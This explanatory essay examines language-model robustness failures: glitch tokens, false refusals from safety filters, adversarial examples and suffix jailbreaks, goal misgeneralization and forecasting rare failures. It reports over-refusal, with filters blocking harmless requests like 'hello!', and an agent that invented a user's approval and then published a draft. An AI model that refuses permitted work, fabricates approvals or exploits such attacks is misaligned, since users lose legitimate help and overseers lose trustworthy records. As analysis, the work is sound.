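| Maintenance Log 447: | 4 of 12 |
| Survey Log 447: The Cartographer of | 1 of 12 |
| Maintenance Log: The Cartographer of | 0 of 12 |
| Maintenance Log 447: The Blacksmith of | 0 of 12 |

If "Cartographer" and "Blacksmith" were equally likely to cause refusals, a split of 12 to 0 would occur less than once in a million tries. The gap between 7 and 4 could easily be due to chance.

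Replacing a cartographer with a blacksmith changes what the text is about, so this comparison doesn't meet the third condition for an accidental trigger. Removing "447" does meet it, because the number is arbitrary and the refusals stopped without it.

No single word explains the pattern, and the filter may have reacted to the model's output rather than the heading. In some refused calls, the interface counted 45 to 70 tokens of output but returned almost none of it, and one reply broke off in the middle of a word. In these calls, Opus 5 had already begun to write when the filter stopped it. Perhaps it tended to write text that resembled something dangerous under the cartographer heading but not under the blacksmith heading. Outsiders can't check this because the interface withholds the text.

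Refusals ended 10.7% of the blogger's 720 calls through this interface, but nearly all of them involved unfinished documents that few people would send. The rate in ordinary use must be far lower.

### Why the system cards report so few refusals

When Anthropic tests a model before release, it measures how often the model declines harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The prompts cover 16 areas of the company's usage policy in seven languages. The results look very different from the reports above:

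| Model | Programming interface, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% |

Anthropic ran this test on Opus 5 without the extra safeguards it uses in production, such as real-time probes, so the 0.09% measures how often the model itself declines. It excludes blocks by filters that run alongside the model, like the one that stopped the maintenance log.

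The test of Fable 5 included both the filters and the switch to another model. If a filter triggered and Opus 4.8 then answered, the test presumably counted the prompt as answered, because Anthropic defines the refusal rate as the share of prompts that the model declined to engage with. Famulare's "hello!" would also count as answered under that definition.

As with prompt layouts, an average can hide inputs that fail every time. One such prompt in 10,000 would be enough to produce a 0.01% failure rate. A standard set of questions is unlikely to include an unfinished maintenance log or to run with a disease database connected. The rates in the system cards can therefore be accurate for typical requests even if some users are blocked every time.

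### Filters meant for other people

A filter that blocks a student's question about natural selection stops an answer that neither the student nor Anthropic objects to. But the filter exists because other people might ask for help with a biological weapon, and it has to classify everyone's requests using the same kind of evidence.

A simple calculation shows why a company might knowingly block harmless questions. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request and R the cost of refusing a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

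pH > (1 − p)R, or p > R / (R + H)

If answering a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the company should block anything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. It would then refuse a request that was 99.9% likely to be innocent. Passing blocked requests to a weaker model makes false alarms less harmful, which justifies blocking even more.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the same reasoning, though Anthropic hasn't published such a formula. The company sets its cybersecurity filters to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

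Other people's actions can therefore change the answers an innocent user gets. In June, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks their method more than 99% of the time, but acknowledged that it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. So a programmer could have a harmless request blocked that the old filter would have allowed.

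Attackers also affect how open a company can be about its filters. Anthropic at first planned to make Fable 5 less useful for building rival AI models, and not to tell users when it did so. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. After two days of criticism, it apologised and made the safeguard visible, which lets users know when it has acted but may also lead to more false refusals. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms while the company adjusted its filters to new threats.

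Some false refusals disappear because a company changes its rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because the company now lets users look for software vulnerabilities, though not write attacks that exploit them. The filter therefore no longer has to distinguish a defender's search for vulnerabilities from an attacker's.

Better filters can help only so much where the rules stay strict, because two people may send the same words for different reasons. Scientists who developed the blood-pressure drug captopril started by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and Anthropic cites this to show how hard it is to separate medicine from weapons research. The company therefore offers exemptions to some security workers and biologists after checking who they are, which gives it evidence that the text of a request can't provide. But these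 exemptions are the wrong remedy for false alarms on text like "hello!", which is harmless whoever sends it.

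## Robustness failure or conflict between principals

A problem is a robustness failure if it would still have happened when every principal wanted the same reply. Otherwise, it comes from a conflict between principals. When the airline's assistant won't discuss the weather, the problem is a conflict, because the assistant would answer the customer if the airline had no objection.

The table applies this agreement test to an example of each kind of failure.

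| Failure | What the principals want | Would it remain if they all agreed? |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch token: a model takes "fortawesome" for a game | A description of the icon library | Yes |
| Split word: a code editor adds a colon after "Nod" | An "e" | Yes |
| Unfinished message: Opus 5 answers three hyphens with an essay | A question about what is missing | Yes |
| Loop: a model writes "end.end.end" until the tokens run out | A finished answer | Yes |
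| Server fault: Thai characters appear in an English reply | English | Yes |
| False refusal: a filter blocks "hello!" | A greeting | Yes, if only the people in this conversation count |

The failures in the first five rows involve no conflict between principals, so fixing them requires changing the tokenizer, the model, the template or the server.

The test depends on what people want, which can differ from what they wrote. One programmer suspected that an enforced output format had caused Gemini 3 Flash to loop. If so, the programmer's own instruction caused the failure, but neither the programmer nor Google wanted a loop.

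Passing the test doesn't make an input an accidental trigger, since a task that is simply too hard for the model passes it too.

### False refusals and invented approvals

Whether a false refusal is a robustness failure or a conflict between principals depends on which users are counted. Mike Famulare and Anthropic both wanted Fable 5 to answer "hello!", so within that conversation the refusal was a robustness failure. But if no user anywhere wanted help with a biological weapon, Anthropic could switch off its biology filter and end the filter's false refusals. Across all users, those refusals therefore result from a conflict between Anthropic and the users who want such help.

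The filter therefore exists because of a conflict with other people, but it blocked this message because of a classification error. A more accurate filter reduces such errors, and checking users' identities eases the conflict.

The blocked question about natural selection in giraffes is harder to classify. Anthropic had no objection to the answer, but it had deliberately set the filter to block almost all biology questions, so the filter does not seem to have malfunctioned. The student went without an answer because of a conflict between Anthropic and somebody else.

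Invented user messages cause a different problem. Claude Code published Gareth Dwyer's draft with its typos, which nobody wanted, so the failure easily passes the agreement test. But the transcript contained a message, apparently from Dwyer, asking it to publish.

Rules for handling conflict between principals depend on who gave each instruction. Suppose an operator tells an agent to deploy a website only after the user approves. If the agent writes the approval itself and then mistakes it for the user's, it can follow the operator's rule perfectly and still do what neither the operator nor the user wanted. Someone who reads the transcript later may also conclude that the user got what they asked for. To apply the agreement test in such a case, a reviewer needs a record that the model can't write to, such as a log of what the user typed.

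### Whether attacks use the same errors

Researchers disagree about how closely attacks are related to ordinary mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, where the usual attack is an adversarial example, a picture changed so slightly that people hardly notice but the classifier mislabels it.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. The input can be ordinary. In what they call a "test set attack", the attacker changes nothing and hopes the classifier will get it wrong. Every classifier with an error rate above zero is vulnerable to this, and a defence that causes more ordinary errors makes the attack easier. On this view, a glitch token causes the same error whether an honest customer or an attacker sends it.

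Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, support this view with a calculation. Take a classifier that separates two kinds of image with a flat boundary, and add random noise of standard deviation σ to every number in an image. If the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

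d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. For an error rate of 1% it is about −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 numbers, and a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54, from the original. An attacker who picks the best direction therefore needs a change less than a twentieth as large as the random one. Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that errors in several networks were about as close as the formula predicts.

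So a classifier that sometimes fails on noisy pictures should also misclassify some pictures very close to clean ones, and no separate defect is needed to explain these errors. The argument applies to language models only by analogy, because it requires inputs that can vary smoothly, as a pixel's brightness does, whereas text changes in discrete steps, such as from "fort awesome" to "fortawesome".

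A jailbreak, however, also needs someone who wants what the developer forbids. If users and developers always wanted the same replies, the model would still have the weakness, but nobody would have a reason to exploit it. Under the agreement test, then, the weakness is a robustness failure and the attack is a conflict between principals, so both sides are partly right.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors. He argued that security usually depends less on the number of errors than on whether they are easy to find, work repeatedly and affect many models. He concluded that developers should weigh accuracy for honest users against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect attackers. In an example that the paper reproduces, one defence was worth the loss in ordinary accuracy only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

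An experiment with artificial data shows how much the two kinds of accuracy can differ. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell points on a sphere from points on a larger sphere around it, in 500 dimensions. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random points. A deliberate search still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, which had a radius of 1. The errors existed before anyone searched for them, as the first view holds, but a user who sent random points would almost never have encountered one.

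The errors that attackers find can also look different from ordinary ones. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) used an image task with a known boundary between the classes. Ordinary errors tended to lie close to that boundary, in cases that people also find difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the researchers allowed only realistic images, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and the rest resembled ordinary ones.

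Glitch tokens don't fit this pattern. "What is fortawesome?" is an easy question, so the wrong answer is as hard to excuse as an adversarial error, but a customer can run into it without looking for it.

### Missing knowledge and fragile knowledge

Even if attacks and accidents both depend on existing errors, those errors may have different causes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that image attacks exploit patterns the classifier has learned well. A classifier uses any pattern that helps it predict the label, including faint ones that people can't see. Such a pattern can be useful on ordinary images and still be easy for an attacker to reverse.

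They tested this with pictures that seemed to have the wrong labels:

1. They took a picture of one class, such as a dog, and chose another class, such as a cat.
2. They changed the picture slightly until an existing classifier took it for a cat. To a person it was still a dog.
3. They labelled it "cat" and did the same for the rest of the training set.
4. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on normal ones with the right labels.

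The new classifier did well. The visible dog could only have misled it, so it must have learned what cats look like from the faint changes. The attack had therefore used real information about cats.

An under-trained token is nearly the opposite case, because the model has learned too little about it. Attackers use a program to search for an optimized suffix, a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to a forbidden request. These tokens can all be common ones, in which case under-training can't explain why the suffix works. The suffix may exploit fragile patterns that the model has learned, as in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment used images and doesn't show that the same happens with text.

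Ilyas and colleagues accept that attacks can have other causes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separate attacks that use real patterns from "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular trained model. To find the bugs, they looked for altered images that fooled one network but not others with the same design and training. They then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the images. About 95% of images from an ordinary attack still fooled the network, but it correctly labelled about 86% of those made to fool it alone.

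Accidental triggers resemble these bugs in that a small change removes the failure. But a bug in this sense is specific to one set of weights, and many glitch tokens would probably come back if the developer retrained the model with the same vocabulary and text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a vocabulary and most of their glitch tokens. So glitch tokens seem to be a third kind of weakness, caused by a gap in the training text that affects every model trained on it.

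Splitting the same text into different tokens showed that the model could handle most glitch strings, but this test would be less informative for a suffix. A program chose the suffix for its effect as one exact sequence of tokens, so almost any change to that sequence might stop it from working, whatever had made it work.

Tang and colleagues found that glitch tokens can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, so repairing these tokens should remove some of the weaknesses that attackers use. But there is little reason to expect the repairs to stop adversarial suffixes made of common tokens.

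### Ability or goals

A model may fail because it breaks down, or because it competently does something nobody wanted. The forum post *2-D Robustness* treats ability and goals as separate dimensions of robustness. According to the post, more ability isn't always better, since a system with the wrong goal may do less harm if it performs poorly in an unfamiliar situation.

Another post, *clarifying inner alignment terminology*, defines capability robustness and objective robustness in terms of a system's "behavioral objective", the goal that its behaviour appears to serve. A system has capability robustness if it still performs well on that objective in situations unlike its training. It has objective robustness if pursuing that objective perfectly would also fit the goal its developers trained it on.

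The standard example of a model learning the wrong goal comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end. It had apparently learned to go right rather than to reach the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common.

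Most of the failures in the table look like failures of ability, since a screen full of exclamation marks doesn't serve any goal. Opus 5's replies to three hyphens are harder to classify, because they were fluent essays and stories, which shows the model could still write. In nearly all training conversations, a likely continuation of the text is also a helpful reply, just as "go right" and "get the coin" led to the same behavior in the game. When the prompt is only three hyphens, a likely continuation and a helpful reply differ, and Opus 5 wrote the continuation.

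But the agent in the game ran right in level after level, whereas Opus 5 stopped writing essays when the message had one fewer hyphen. If a wrong goal caused a failure, the same wrong result should recur as the input changes. An accidental trigger, by definition, loses its effect after a small change, so a stable wrong goal is an unlikely explanation, though a goal that only certain inputs bring out is still possible.

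Not everyone thinks the distinction is clear enough to use. Readers of *2-D Robustness* argued about a panda picture that a classifier mislabels after a tiny change. One called it a failure of ability, and another asked why it wasn't a failure of the objective, if the objective was to label pandas correctly. Langosco and colleagues also say that the two are hard to separate outside reinforcement learning, and cite adversarial examples. Under their definition, an investigator has to judge whether a whole course of actions looks more like the pursuit of a goal than like an undirected routine, and a single odd reply is very little evidence for that.

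### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, avoid guessing at goals and measure how consistent a model's errors are. They ask a model the same question at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has bias but no variance. A model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance, and it runs from 0 to 1.

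Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and other problems. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but the errors in the long attempts were much less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy.

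They therefore expect advanced AI's failures at complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Failures without an adversary seem to fit that description, but they also show that bias isn't the same as a goal. ChatGPT reliably turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute". That error is almost pure bias, but nobody would conclude from it that the model had a goal of producing that word.

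The result also depends on what the investigator varies. Suppose a model always answers a question correctly in nine wordings and always incorrectly in a tenth. Count a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0:

| What the investigator repeats | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tenth wording | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| All ten wordings equally often | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

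An accidental trigger looks like a consistent error to the person who keeps sending it, and like a nearly random one to someone who studies all the ways of asking the same question. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging E attempts divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. Repeating the same words therefore won't help a user whose wording triggers the error, but asking in several different wordings and taking the most common answer will.

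One model's accidental error can also cause a systematic error in another. The grader that accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer was misreading its input, but the model trained on its verdicts learned to give empty answers all the time. Hägele and colleagues count this kind of error, where the training objective differs from the intended one, as a separate part of the bias. They believe it played no meaningful role in their tasks, but worry that it will dominate as models improve where objectives are poor.

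### Rare failures among billions of messages

A very rare failure can still happen every day if a model handles enough messages. Welingelichte Kringen's *Hoe mensen ChatGPT echt gebruiken* summarises an OpenAI study that put ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion messages a day from 700 million weekly users, or about 3.6 per user. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reports that the service had close to a billion weekly users by July 2026. At the same rate per user, they would send about 3.6 billion messages a day. The true figure is probably higher, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time.

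| Share of messages that fail | Failures per day | Chance of seeing at least one in a test of 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 360,000 | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 3,600 | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 3.6 | 0.001% |

A developer could carefully test 10,000 messages, find no failures, and still release a model that fails thousands of times a day. To be 95% confident that fewer than one message in a million fails, the developer would have to test about 3 million messages without a failure.

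Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each message i its own probability p_i of producing the unwanted behaviour. The chance of at least one case among n messages is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

If all 3.6 billion messages had a one-in-a-billion chance, this would be about 97% for a single day.

The failure probability of each input matters because an average can hide inputs that always fail. If every message has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the 3,600 people affected each day can ask again. Asking again doesn't help someone whose work involves a product name or file header that triggers the failure every time.

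Jones and colleagues try to use a small test to predict how often a model will fail on the worst prompts in a larger set. They estimate the probability of failure on each test prompt, take the ten highest, and extend the trend. Suppose the model fails on the worst prompt in a hundred with probability 10⁻⁴ and on the worst in a thousand with probability 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, to 2.25 and then about 1.69. The model should then fail about once in 178 attempts on the worst prompt in 10,000, and about once in 49 on the worst in 100,000.

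The forecasting method was tested mainly on requests for dangerous information. When it used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. For assistants with ordinary jobs, such as sales or medicine, it also predicted the highest probability of choosing a misaligned action, such as seeking power, with an average error of 0.05.

Extending the method from 1,000 prompts to the 3.6 billion in a day of ChatGPT would be much riskier. That is a factor of 3.6 million, and Jones and colleagues tested deployments only up to a thousand times larger than their samples. They also assume that the test prompts resemble the real ones and that the sample reveals how the worst cases behave. Glitch tokens could easily break the second assumption. If one message in a million contains a token that always causes a failure, a sample of 1,000 will miss all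 such messages 99.9% of the time, and the prompts it does include will give no evidence of them.

A direct search like Land and Bartolo's can find those tokens, but it doesn't show whether anyone will ever type them. Jones and colleagues warn that optimizing for a failure can turn up cases too rare to occur in practice.

### What people choose to post

Much of what the public knows about these failures comes from posts that spread widely, and people don't post a random sample of replies. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues searched Twitter for #NotHotDog to collect pictures that had fooled "Not Hotdog", an app that decides whether a photo shows a hot dog. They found a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. The app was reasonably accurate on natural pictures, but nobody could have learned from the tweets how often it failed.

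The number of posts about a failure depends on three things:

posts = messages × share that fail × share of failures that people post

Suppose a model drops a space from one reply in 10,000, and one in a million of the people affected posts about it. Suppose it also writes something eerie in one reply in 10 million, and one in ten of the people affected posts about it. At 3.6 billion messages a day, the model drops a space 360,000 times a day, which leads to about one post every three days. Eerie replies are a thousand times rarer, at 360 a day, but lead to 36 posts a day, a hundred times as many.

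Popular posts also change the number of messages. After reading about the seahorse emoji or "see the below", many people tried the prompt themselves, so the number of later posts partly reflected curiosity. People who got a normal reply had less reason to post about it.

The bias can also hide failures. Anthropic's routing fault made many of Claude's replies worse, but people are unlikely to share a screenshot of a slightly worse answer. A user who doesn't notice that the model changed one character in a long product code can't report the error.

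A viral post is still useful if it includes the exact prompt and the model's name, because other people can then send the prompt many times and count the normal replies as well as the strange ones. The blogger at Austin's Nerdy Things did this with three hyphens, and those counts are better evidence of how often the failure happens than screenshots are.
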